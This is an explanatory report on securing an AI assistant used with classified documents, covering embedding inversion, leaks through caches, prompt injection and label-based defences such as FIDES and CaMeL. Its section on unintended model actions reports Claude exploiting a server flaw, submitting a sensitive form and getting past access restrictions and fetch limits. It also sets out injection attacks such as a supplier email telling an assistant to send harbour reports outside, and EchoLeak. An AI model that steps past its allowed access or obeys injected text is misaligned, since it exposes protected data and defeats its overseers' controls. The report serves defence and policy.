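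The ministry's passages would be longer, so an attacker might recover only fragments, but a name or a place may be the most sensitive part of an intelligence report. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from Wikipedia biographies. From invented medical records, they recovered half the patients' surnames. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes at first, but much more after retraining the attack software on medical text.

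Storing the numbers less precisely may not help much. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding them to eight bits weakened the attack, but Chakraborttii and colleagues found that the same rounding preserved 93% of the reconstruction quality, perhaps because their reconstructions were rougher to begin with. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes an attack that doesn't need separate training for each kind of index. The attack recovered sensitive information from company emails at a rate above 80%, so unusual indexing software offers little protection.

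The index therefore needs the combined label of its documents, even if it stores none of their text. North's own index is labelled (Secret, {North}). An index of all three groups' reports is labelled (Secret, {North, East, West}), so its administrators and backups need that label too.

### Caches, conversation history and logs

A cache can bypass the access filter. Suppose the commander asks for a comparison of what North and East know about the harbour, and the server saves the answer. A North analyst then asks almost the same question. If the cache matches questions only by their wording, she gets the saved answer, including East's material, without a search. Arceo and Narsing warn that cached results can cross boundaries this way, though they did not test it. The ministry can keep a separate cache for each label, but the system would then repeat some work.

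Conversation history can have a similar effect because the software resends earlier messages with each new question. If an analyst moves from North to West, her old conversations still contain North's material. The server should check her current access to every source each time she continues a conversation. This is possible only if the history records which reports each answer used. When an answer builds on an earlier one, the history must also list the earlier answer's sources under the new answer.

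Wilcom recommends that logs record who asked what, which model ran, what data it retrieved and which filters applied. Investigators would need all of this after a leak, but it would be just as useful to an attacker. The ministry can log report numbers instead of whole passages, but the questions alone may be Secret if they name a source or an operation.

### Cleaning up a spillage

If someone loads a Top Secret report into North's Secret index and analysts use the assistant for a week before anyone notices, the ministry has to deal with several kinds of copies.

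| Copy | Clean-up | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Vector index | Remove the report, rebuild the index and destroy the old files | Backups and other earlier copies |
| Caches | Empty them completely | Copies on a provider's servers |
| Conversation history | Find every answer that used the report, then delete it or move it to a Top Secret system | Later answers based on it, and text that users copied elsewhere |
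| Logs | Move the affected entries to a Top Secret system | Error reports and exports to other tools |

A major advantage of retrieval over fine-tuning is that the model's weights need no clean-up unless someone has since trained a model on the conversations.

Deleting the report from the index with the usual command is not enough. Chakraborttii and colleagues deleted 500 records from the database ChromaDB, which then returned no results for them, but all 500 sets of numbers were still in its files. Another database, Weaviate, took up more disk space after a deletion than before. Deleted records can also keep affecting searches. In a test with a third system, 95% of result lists differed depending on whether a record was only marked as deleted or actually removed.

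Rebuilding the index removes the record from the new files but not from copies made earlier. When the researchers encrypted the deleted numbers and destroyed the key, they could recover nothing. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. Destroying a key makes a backup unreadable only if the backup was already encrypted with that key. An ordinary database deletion can also leave the key recoverable from the disk.

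If a clerk copies a Secret file to the wrong computer, the cleanup is simpler because the ministry can destroy the whole disk without knowing which parts held the file. With an assistant, the ministry first has to find out where the text went, and the best evidence is the list of sources attached to each answer. If that list is missing or incomplete, the ministry can destroy the index, caches and history together and build a new index from the original reports. Rebuilding is quick for 500 reports, but the analysts would lose their saved work.

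### What suppliers to US agencies claim

Unstructured and Ask Sage, two suppliers of retrieval software to US agencies, say they can give commercial models access to restricted documents without the models learning from them. In German's account, an analyst who works on Iraq searches a secure library containing only documents related to her tasks. Neither the library nor the model's training data contains classified documents on China, so the model can't answer a question about secret sources there.

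This design is sound if the library contains only what she may read. Deciding what belongs in it is harder. A report on Chinese weapons sales to Iraq could belong in two libraries, or only some of its paragraphs might belong in hers. German does not report any independent test of how well the products handle such cases. Ask Sage has subscribers on 14,000 teams in 27 agencies, which shows demand for the product but does not show that it keeps compartments apart.

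German also reports that secure systems often erase questions and answers when a session ends. That reduces the number of copies, but it conflicts with Wilcom's advice to log every query in detail, unless the product keeps an audit log after clearing the conversation. A buyer should ask what the product erases, since "no memory" may describe only the model.

### When the permissions are already too broad

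An access filter can only enforce existing permissions. The UK's Government Digital Service warned that Copilot can expose old mistakes in those permissions. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news item about customers who found that Copilot let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. In such cases, Copilot may be following the permissions exactly as they were set.

The same weakness can appear in military systems without a chatbot. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that a 2025 US Army memo on a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control warned, "We cannot control who sees what". According to dev.ua, anyone admitted to the system could reach all its applications and data. Army officials said they had fixed the problems immediately. Anduril, one of the companies involved, called the memo an outdated snapshot, and its partner Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in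 its platform. The programme moved from prototyping to delivery in June, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). If the ministry had connected an assistant to the original prototype, even a perfect filter would have let every user search everything.

*Protection Is Not One Event* cites a study in which some retrieval defences remained vulnerable when only 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong. For the ministry, that would be 25 to 50 reports with the wrong level or group.

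The ministry should therefore check its permissions before it connects the assistant. It can search for files open to all staff, compare group lists with current postings and ask each report's owner to confirm its label. It can then sign in to test accounts with different access and ask the assistant about medical notes, disciplinary cases and other groups' reports. If an answer contains something the account shouldn't have access to, the ministry must correct the permissions on the original file as well as the label in the index. Otherwise the mistake will return the next time the software copies permissions from the files.

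## What happens when a document can give the model instructions?

An access filter controls which documents reach the model, but not what the model does after reading them. Suppose a supplier emails an analyst in North about a fuel delivery, and the email also tells any AI assistant to send recent harbour reports to an outside address. The analyst would find this odd and ignore it, but her assistant might follow the instruction.

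Prompt injection is text in a document or message that a model treats as an instruction, although no authorized user gave it. Classification regimes assume that data does not control the system that processes it. That assumption was safe for paper, because a misleading report could fool its reader but could not itself retrieve other reports and send them elsewhere. A model that follows injected instructions could do both if it has the necessary access.

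### One stream of text

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. Suppose a clerk types a surname into the search box of a personnel database. Badly written software pastes the surname into a command in SQL, the usual database language, so if the clerk types text that looks like a command, the database may run it. Programmers have known about this weakness, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years, and they have a reliable fix. The software sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the clerk typed as a name to look up, even if it looks like a command.

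A language model has no strict separation between instructions and the other text it reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical assistant keeps its conversation as a list of messages from the developer, the user, and tools that fetch emails or files. Before each reply, the software joins the list into a single string. Markers show where each message begins, but the model processes them as more text. Training can make a model likely to favour the developer's and user's messages over a sentence in an email, but it can't guarantee that the model will.

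The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the government and public on computer security, warned about this in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He thinks developers may therefore never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

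David C suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. Developers can normally fix this flaw, but for a model, David C advises them to assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call, and to limit the tools accordingly. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology.

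A further difficulty is that users often want the assistant to follow instructions in a document, as when the analyst asks it to carry out the tasks in her section head's memo.

### A Secret assistant reads an unclassified email

Suppose the analyst's assistant runs at (Secret, {North}) and somebody has copied the supplier's email onto the Secret network. The assistant may read the email, because reading down is allowed. If it then puts a report's contents into a message to the supplier, it breaks the "no write down" rule.

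If software outside the model enforces that rule, the leak fails. The mail server receives a message from a (Secret, {North}) session, finds that the recipient's address is unclassified, and refuses to send it, however the email is worded. Bell and LaPadula assumed that a program might be hostile, so their rules also work well against an assistant that has started to follow a stranger's instructions.

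The ministry's analysts will want the assistant to answer suppliers, and those answers are unclassified. Somebody may propose making the assistant a trusted subject, exempt from the rule against writing to a lower classification level, because its standing instructions tell it to leave secrets out. Bell required that any subject given such an exemption be shown never to mix information from different levels. Nobody can show this for a model that may take instructions from whatever it reads.

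A rule about levels also doesn't prevent harm within one level. The email could lead the assistant to delete North's reports, put a false fuel figure in a summary, or send an analyst's unfinished draft to everyone in North. These actions all stay at (Secret, {North}), so every check passes. Similarly, a message could lead the personnel assistant to change the bank account that receives somebody's salary, and that person would go unpaid even though no information had moved to a lower level.

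### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which 20,000 UK civil servants had tried in autumn 2024, had a serious flaw of this kind in 2025. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft that January, according to Windows Central, and named it EchoLeak.

Fortune (2025) reported that an outsider could have used EchoLeak to obtain internal information such as emails, spreadsheets and chats. The victim wouldn't have had to click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot's protections, which are meant to keep one person's files from another, didn't help here, presumably because Copilot was working for a user entitled to read the files.

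Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent*. The company disclosed it in June, rated it critical, and said nobody had exploited it and no customers were affected. The US agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in its assessment, which is included in a public vulnerability database entry (GCVE, 2025). CISA judged that attackers could have automated the attack and that its technical impact would have been total.

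The evidence that nobody exploited EchoLeak comes mostly from Microsoft, which runs the service and holds the logs. There is no particular reason to doubt it. But the fix closed only one route into Copilot. David C's argument, published six months later, is about models in general, so it applies to Copilot too.

### Grading sources by trustworthiness

Kenneth Biba, who like Bell and LaPadula worked at MITRE, proposed a model for this kind of harm in the 1970s. He gave every program and file an integrity level, which records how far it can be trusted, and turned the reading and writing rules upside down. A program may read only files at least as trustworthy as itself, and may change only files no more trustworthy than itself:

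read if I(program) ≤ I(file); write if I(file) ≤ I(program).

Under these rules the payroll program can't read a stranger's email, and a program that does read such emails can't change the payroll.

An assistant that could read nothing from strangers would be of little use for correspondence. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything but its own level drops to that of the least trustworthy file it has read:

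I(program, after reading) = min(I(program), I(file)).

David C recommends a very similar approach, taken from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. The supplier can't open Secret reports, so the assistant can't open them while it processes the supplier's email. This is safe, but the analyst can no longer ask the assistant whether the supplier's account agrees with what North already knows.

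A document's integrity has to be graded separately from its secrecy. A Secret report may reproduce an intercepted message written by a foreign officer with every reason to mislead the ministry. A public notice from the ministry's own press office isn't sensitive, but its source is trusted. If the ministry graded the integrity of its 500 reports accurately, it would probably find untrusted text in many of them.

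None of the three countries' general classification rules seems to grade documents by who wrote them. Canada and the US do rate systems for integrity, but the rating doesn't show who wrote the information, so a system with a high integrity rating may still accept email from anyone. The UK considers likely attackers when it chooses a tier, but the tier applies to the information that needs protection.

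Intelligence analysts use something closer to an integrity label. Under a scheme used in NATO, they grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. These grades help a reader decide what to believe. The ministry could start from them when designing integrity labels, although a reliable source may still pass on somebody else's hostile text.

### Labels that follow the data

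Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that tracks secrecy and integrity together. In its richer form, a label lists who may read an item and who might have written it. When the model combines two items, the permitted readers shrink to those on both lists, as with UK caveats, while the possible writers add up:

writers(answer) = writers(a) ∪ writers(b).

A North report has 45 permitted readers, all on the ministry's staff. The email has two, the analyst and the supplier. Only the analyst may read both, so only the analyst may read an answer that draws on both. The supplier is also one of that answer's possible writers.

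The model can't send a message or delete a file by itself. It has to request a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. FIDES checks the labels at that point, using two policies:

- **Trusted action:** a call with real consequences goes ahead only if untrusted text did not influence it.
- **Permitted flow:** information goes out only if every recipient may read everything it draws on.

Either policy stops the assistant from sending a report to the supplier, but only the first stops it from deleting a file, because a deletion sends nothing to anyone.

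Applied simply, the first policy cripples the assistant, because a single email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES gets around this by hiding the email from the model that makes decisions. Suppose the analyst asks for a summary of her three newest emails, to go to her section head:

1. The planning model requests the emails. The software stores them under a name, such as "emails_0", and shows the planning model only that name.
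2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize "emails_0". The software stores the summary under another name.
3. The planning model asks the software to send the stored summary to the section head. The software checks the labels, inserts the text and sends it.

The supplier's words can't change the recipient or add another action, because the planning model never receives them. They can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty. The ministry could also require the message to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of outside email.

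Some tasks require information from inside a document. If the analyst wants a calendar entry whenever somebody asks for a meeting, the planning model's next step depends on whether anybody did. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can reasonably allow the planning model to use it in choosing that step.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and a set of prompt injections. The task columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

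| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The simple average over the four settings falls from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES. Many of the failures are intended. For instance, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

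The zeros depend partly on judgement. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspection. The attacks they discounted across all the systems included some that altered text without changing the agent's actions. An intelligence analyst might count those as successes, since a false sentence in a summary could be the attack's whole purpose.

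FIDES also leaves a version of the covert channel open. It controls what a message contains but not what someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant contacts a supplier only when a Secret report mentions a fuel shortage, the supplier learns about the shortage when the message arrives, even if the message itself is harmless.

With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to label systems. In practice, an ordinary agent asks a person to approve every action with consequences, whereas a labelled agent has to ask only when an action fails a check. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. When nobody was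 available to approve actions, the ordinary agent finished 24% of tasks, FIDES finished 50%, and a new version that had access to the policies while planning finished 59%.

Fewer requests may also lead to better decisions, because people who see approval boxes all day stop reading them. The new version can prompt a user to vouch for a whole document instead. If an email lists ten tasks, the analyst approves it once rather than ten times. She then has to spot anything that doesn't belong, which is easy in a short email and much harder in a 20-page report.

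### CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich proposed a stricter design called CaMeL. A privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program for the whole task before the system opens any documents. While the program runs, a second model without tools processes the documents' text.

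The program may contain branches, such as "if there is a meeting request, open the calendar". Text in an email can affect which branch runs but can't add a new one. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). It uses those records to allow or deny each tool call. Without them, an attacker who couldn't alter the program might still alter the data that a legitimate step sends out.

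In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models in October. The test wasn't fully independent, because the team includes Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's original designers. They divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents, with one agent assigning work to the others, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The success rate fell the most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%.

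CaMeL also reduced the success rate on a separate set of professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This is partly because the privileged model must write code for results it hasn't seen, so engineers have to document the exact form of every tool's output in advance.

All the attacks that still succeeded did so where one agent passed a request to another. The first agent included outside text in the request, and the second treated the whole request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, with their labels attached. No attack then succeeded, though performance fell by a further 3.2 points on average. For the ministry, a mail agent and a report agent that are each safe alone may therefore be unsafe together.

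They ran these tests without any policies on where data may go, so the figures measure how well CaMeL protects the choice of actions, not whether it would keep North's reports from East.

### What filters and training achieve

Most suppliers rely on less restrictive defences, such as scanning incoming text for likely injections or training the model to give less weight to instructions inside documents. These defences reduce the number of successful attacks and leave the assistant's abilities mostly intact. In Costa and colleagues' test, a filter that removed unnecessary tools at the start of each task cut successful attacks from 152 to 20.

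Training has also made models better at resisting instructions planted in documents. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, and Fable 5 failed to resist 1.5% of them. But the attacks came from a fixed, public collection, and a foreign intelligence service would write its own.

A public competition gives a better idea of what happens when people adapt. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model gave way to some of them. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, someone who tried 200 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

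1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker should do better than the average participant. Some strategies also worked on several model families, so changing supplier may not help much. The organizers have repeated the contest with the UK and US governments' AI institutes, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers defeated a combination of two well-known training methods every time, and 12 other defences of this type about as easily. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

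Training and label checks work well together because training reduces how often the assistant attempts something harmful, and label checks limit what happens when it does. A company that wants help with its correspondence may reasonably accept training alone, but a ministry that holds compartmented information can't, because one successful attack is enough to reveal the name of a source.

### Software or staff?

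Label checks treat an assistant as an untrusted program, but suppliers often describe agents in warmer terms. In November 2025, Microsoft advised organizations in *Beware of double agents* to treat AI as "a teammate, not a threat", although it also warned that some agents might become double agents.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should assume any advanced model they deploy could be compromised, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights the way engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code. He therefore wants companies to treat models as insider risks, like employees with powerful access who may make mistakes or fall under somebody else's control.

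Nadella proposes measures familiar from personnel security. Each model would get an identity, limited privileges, a log of its actions and a boundary it can't cross, and an authorized person could halt it mid-task. These controls would sit outside the model, and no model would check its own work. Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to ensure that what they write reliably reflects their actual reasoning. Microsoft sells security products as well as AI, so it stands to gain from this advice, though the advice agrees with David C's.

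Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out the day before Nadella's article and supports his point about mistakes. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
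- It used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the cases involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the cases much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It found that the models in those earlier incidents had taken harmful actions while trying to complete the exercises it had set them, and had never tried to hide the evidence. Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

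All four behaviours can occur without a hostile document. FIDES and CaMeL are limited here because both treat the planning model as trustworthy and only the documents as suspect. Suppose an analyst in North asks about a harbour, and the planning model, without being instructed to, tries to use a shared account that can open East's reports. No untrusted text influenced that call, so the trusted-action policy would allow it. The ministry has to block it with ordinary permissions that keep the assistant from using the shared account.

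A model can't earn a security clearance through a long record of good behaviour. A clearance presumes a person whose past investigators can examine, and who signs an undertaking and can lose a career or go to prison for breaking it. A model's training text is too large for anyone to read, and punishment can't deter the model. A contract can bind the developer, but it gives a reason to trust the developer rather than the model.

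Clearance also assumes that the holder knows whose orders to follow. A cleared officer who gets a letter from a stranger asking for a Secret report should refuse and tell the security office. People do fall for such requests, so the difference between people and models is partly one of degree. But people tend to fail one at a time, and if a letter fools one officer in a hundred, the other 99 may report it. The ministry's assistants all run the same weights, so text that works on one copy will probably work on many before anyone notices.

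The ministry should therefore authorize the assistant as software and give it no clearance, but monitor it as closely as it would a powerful member of staff. Each copy can have a separate account, so that staff can tell the assistant's actions from the analyst's in the log. The assistant may read no more than the user's label allows. Security staff can watch for refused tool calls, which David C notes may be the first sign of an attacker refining an attack. A duty officer can stop any session.

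For the supplier's email, the safest arrangement uses two assistants. One runs on the unclassified network, where it drafts replies and cannot reach the Secret reports. The other can compare a copy of the email with North's reports but has no tool for sending anything outside. The analyst reads both results, and if her reply needs a fact from a report, she has to find out whether that fact may leave the Secret network.

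## Who decides the level of what a model writes?

Classification regimes assume that a person judges the level of each new document and each new combination of facts. For example, somebody has to judge the level of a sentence from an AI assistant's answer before an analyst copies it into a letter to a supplier. An assistant can write hundreds of texts a day, and some will combine facts that nobody has combined before.

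### Who may classify

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Under Obama's order, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials authorized in writing may make that decision. Each delegation names a person or a position, and officials who miss their yearly training lose the authority until they take the training.

Derivative classification doesn't require original classification authority, because someone with that authority has already made the judgement. The writer copies the marking from the source or looks it up in a classification guide, which lists an organization's sensitive topics and their levels. For example, a guide might list a ship's future port visits as Secret. A senior official must approve each guide personally and in writing.

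A model can suggest a marking for its summary of a North report, but a person still has to adopt it, because the order assigns marking to "persons". The summary otherwise looks like ordinary derivative classification.

An answer is harder to classify when it contains a secret found in none of its sources. It has no source marking to copy, so it needs an original classification decision unless a guide covers the topic. An employee without the authority to make that decision who writes something she believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. If an assistant produced ten such answers a day and the agency took the full 30 days for each, 300 would be awaiting a decision at any time.

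### Three harmless documents

Suppose the ministry's clerks can also search three unclassified documents. A maintenance schedule shows that a supply ship leaves the repair yard on 3 May. A port notice closes a berth in a northern harbour to civilian ships from 9 to 12 May, for a naval vessel the same length as the supply ship. A newsletter for the families of an engineer company gives 4 May as the deadline for parcels, "before everyone sails".

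A clerk asks when the company's leave forms are due. The assistant answers and adds that the company will probably be at the northern harbour from 9 May. The added sentence gives a unit, a place and a future date, which together might well be Secret. Under the lattice model, the sentence is unclassified because all three of its sources are unclassified.

The three countries' rules all recognize aggregation, but they leave the decision to different people at different times.

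| Country | Rule | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unclassified items may be classified together if they reveal a connection that none reveals alone and that meets the test of harm | An official with original authority, directly or through a guide | When somebody notices the combination |
| Canada | A collection, or what people could infer from it, may need a higher rating than its items | A committee in the organization, with advice from lead agencies | Before the system opens |
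| United Kingdom | Large sets can stay at OFFICIAL with extra controls, unless losing the whole set would do the harm that defines SECRET | The department responsible for the information | When it chooses markings and controls |

These rules suit a collection that somebody can examine as a whole. The model, however, combines three documents out of thousands in a few seconds to answer one clerk. Nobody with authority to classify the answer sees it before the clerk does, so if it is Secret, it has already reached a system and a person not cleared for it.

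In February 2024, DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* reported that Task Force Lima, the US Defense Department's group on generative AI, was writing a guide for the military's use of these models. Its commander, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, said that pieces of operational information, or details from maintenance manuals, could together reveal where a unit would be and when. He said this risk existed before language models, but that their speed and the amount of information they could reach made it worse. His team was also helping with a guide for the whole government.

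Lugo called the department's guide one of his required deliverables, and the task force's 18 months ran out around February 2025. It isn't clear that either guide was released. ISOO's March 2026 notice about guidance on AI and classified information may have resulted from the interagency work, but there is no public link between the two.

### How well models infer what nobody wrote down

One defence contractor tried to demonstrate the risk. In *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?*, Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024) took 15 internal documents about a piece of software and treated the name of the tool used to build it, Unreal Engine, as the secret. Nine documents mentioned the tool. The researchers removed every reference to it from four of the nine, about 70% of all the references, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,568 questions and answers made from the collection.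 When they asked which software the developers had used, the model answered correctly.

This is weak evidence of inference. Five documents still gave the answer, so the model could have memorized it, and the team asked only one question. The test does show that removing a secret from some documents is little use if others still contain it.

Better evidence comes from work on privacy. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, income and age. A user might never name a city but complain about a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of its top three was right 95% of the time. Human readers supplied the answer key, so some "right" guesses may have been mistakes that people and models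 shared.

Fine-tuned models can make similar connections without seeing the clues together in a prompt. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris. Smaller models were much less reliable. All these models are now old, and it would be rash to assume that current ones infer less.

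A plausible inference can still be false. The clerk's answer depends on three guesses: that the ship in the port notice is the supply ship, that the engineers are sailing on it, and that the dates will hold. If each guess had an independent 85% chance of being right, all three would be right only 61% of the time. Lugo also said he didn't know whether people could trust that a model's apparent secret was real.

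If the ministry classified only the true inferences, the marking would confirm them. A clerk could ask about five units, see that the system withheld one answer as Secret, and conclude that the withheld answer was correct. The ministry also can't check each inference without involving somebody who knows the real plan.

A rule that applies whether or not the answer is true avoids both problems. An official could list sensitive combinations in the classification guide, such as a named unit, a place and a future date, and software could withhold from a clerk any answer that contains all three. This would block some harmless answers about training courses. It would also miss combinations that nobody thought to list, as Denning's approach to names and salaries did in the 1970s.

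### Marking an answer by its highest source

The simplest rule for answers that draw on classified passages, taken from the lattice model, is to give each answer the highest classification level in the language model's input and every need-to-know category in that input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that this is the only safe assumption at present, because nobody can reliably trace which parts of the input influenced which parts of the output. Costa and colleagues call the rule sound but possibly too conservative.

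The cost adds up quickly. Suppose the ministry keeps unclassified reference papers and Secret reports in one index on its Secret network, and one passage in eight is Secret. The assistant retrieves eight passages for each question. If the passages were independent, the chance that at least one is Secret would be

1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66%.

So about two thirds of the answers would be Secret, although only an eighth of the material is. A follow-up question raises that share, because the software resends the earlier exchange to the model.

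| Questions so far | Passages that could affect the answer | Chance that the answer is Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 66% |
| 2 | 16 | 88% |
| 3 | 24 | 96% |
| 5 | 40 | 99.5% |

The first figure is probably too high because real passages aren't independent. A question about fuel deliveries may retrieve eight Secret passages, while one about travel forms may retrieve none. The direction is still right, and the level can only rise within a conversation.

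Computer scientists call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it in groups of agents that pass work to one another. The simulation did not use a language model. Once an agent received sensitive information, it kept the high label from then on. In 20-step tasks with four sensitive steps, the share of steps run at the high label was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than under the best arrangement.

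Using more agents reduced the spread because each agent saw less. But if every agent can contact every other, there are 10 connections to monitor with five agents and 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement completely stopped labels from rising, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need a way to lower them.

Under the US order, the power to change a classification mark belongs to the official who first classified the information, a successor or a supervisor with the right authority. An analyst who thinks a mark is too high can challenge it but can't change it herself.

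The rule also depends on accurate markings on every input. MeriTalk quotes Randy Resnick, who directs the Pentagon's office for zero trust, a security approach that checks every request for data. He described data tagging and labels as "something that has been missing in the department".

### Marking by paragraph

US documents already carry a level for each portion as well as for the whole. If each paragraph of an answer draws on one of the eight passages, only 12.5% of paragraphs would be Secret on average. With two passages per paragraph the figure is 23%, and with three it is 33%. The whole answer would still take the level of its highest paragraph, but a reader could copy an unclassified paragraph elsewhere.

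These figures hold only if the software can identify the passages used in each paragraph. Asking the model to cite its sources isn't enough, since it may leave one out. The model has read all eight passages before it starts writing, so a Secret detail can end up in a paragraph that cites only unclassified papers.

*GIF* (2026) describes software for estimating how much a passage influences a model's output. The software slightly changes the numbers representing the passage and calculates how much information about the change shows up in the output. Ignoring passages with little influence is risky because a secret can be as small as a yes or no, such as whether an operation is going ahead.

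Costa and colleagues mention a safer variant by Siddiqui and colleagues. Software identifies the items that influenced an answer, then has the model write the answer again from those items alone. The new answer can take the lower label because the model did not receive the other items when writing it.

The ministry could use the same idea without measuring anything. The software would first give the model only the seven unclassified passages and have it write the main text. In a separate run, the model would receive all eight passages and write a short Secret addendum. Obama's order already requires a classified addendum, whenever practicable, when classified information makes up a small part of an otherwise unclassified document.

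The main text can't contain anything from the Secret passage, however the model behaves. It could still reveal a secret by aggregation, since seven unclassified passages may combine as the clerk's three documents did. Paragraph marks don't help here, because each paragraph may be unclassified on its own.

### Can a model choose the level?

Another approach is to have a model read the finished text and choose its level, as a trained official would. Researchers have tested this on old or leaked government documents, since these come with the levels officials gave them.

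Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, studied nearly a million US State Department cables from the 1970s. Their software could identify 90% of the classified cables while wrongly flagging fewer than 11% of the unclassified ones. If a classifier did as well on 1,000 of a language model's answers, 125 of which contained Secret information, it would miss about 13 of those and wrongly flag up to 96 of the rest.

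| Method | Answers marked Secret | Marked unnecessarily | Secret answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level in the input | 656 | 531 | 0 |
| Classifier with 90% detection and 11% false alarms | 209 | 96 | 12 |

The classifier is far less of a nuisance, but it misses 12 secrets. That may be acceptable while the text stays in North's own folder, where a mark that is too low does little harm at first, but even one miss can be serious if the text is going to an outside supplier.

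Results are worse for Top Secret, the highest level. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, tested several methods on declassified documents from the Digital National Security Archive. The documents came from DISC, a dataset that Bass, Albanese and Zampieri built for such research. The best model, DeBERTa, recognized just over 70% of the Top Secret documents and would have given the rest a lower marking. Its average score across the levels, which counts both misses and false alarms, was 0.75 out of 1. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more Top Secret documents.

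Gelbard and Hamilton had little training data, and some of it contained scanning errors. They also worried that text inside a document might reveal its level. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in leaked diplomatic cables in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*. A simple classifier was 99% accurate on the raw cables, many of which contained leftover marks such as an "(S)" at the start of a paragraph. After the team removed these marks from a set of 16,000 cables, accuracy fell to 86%.

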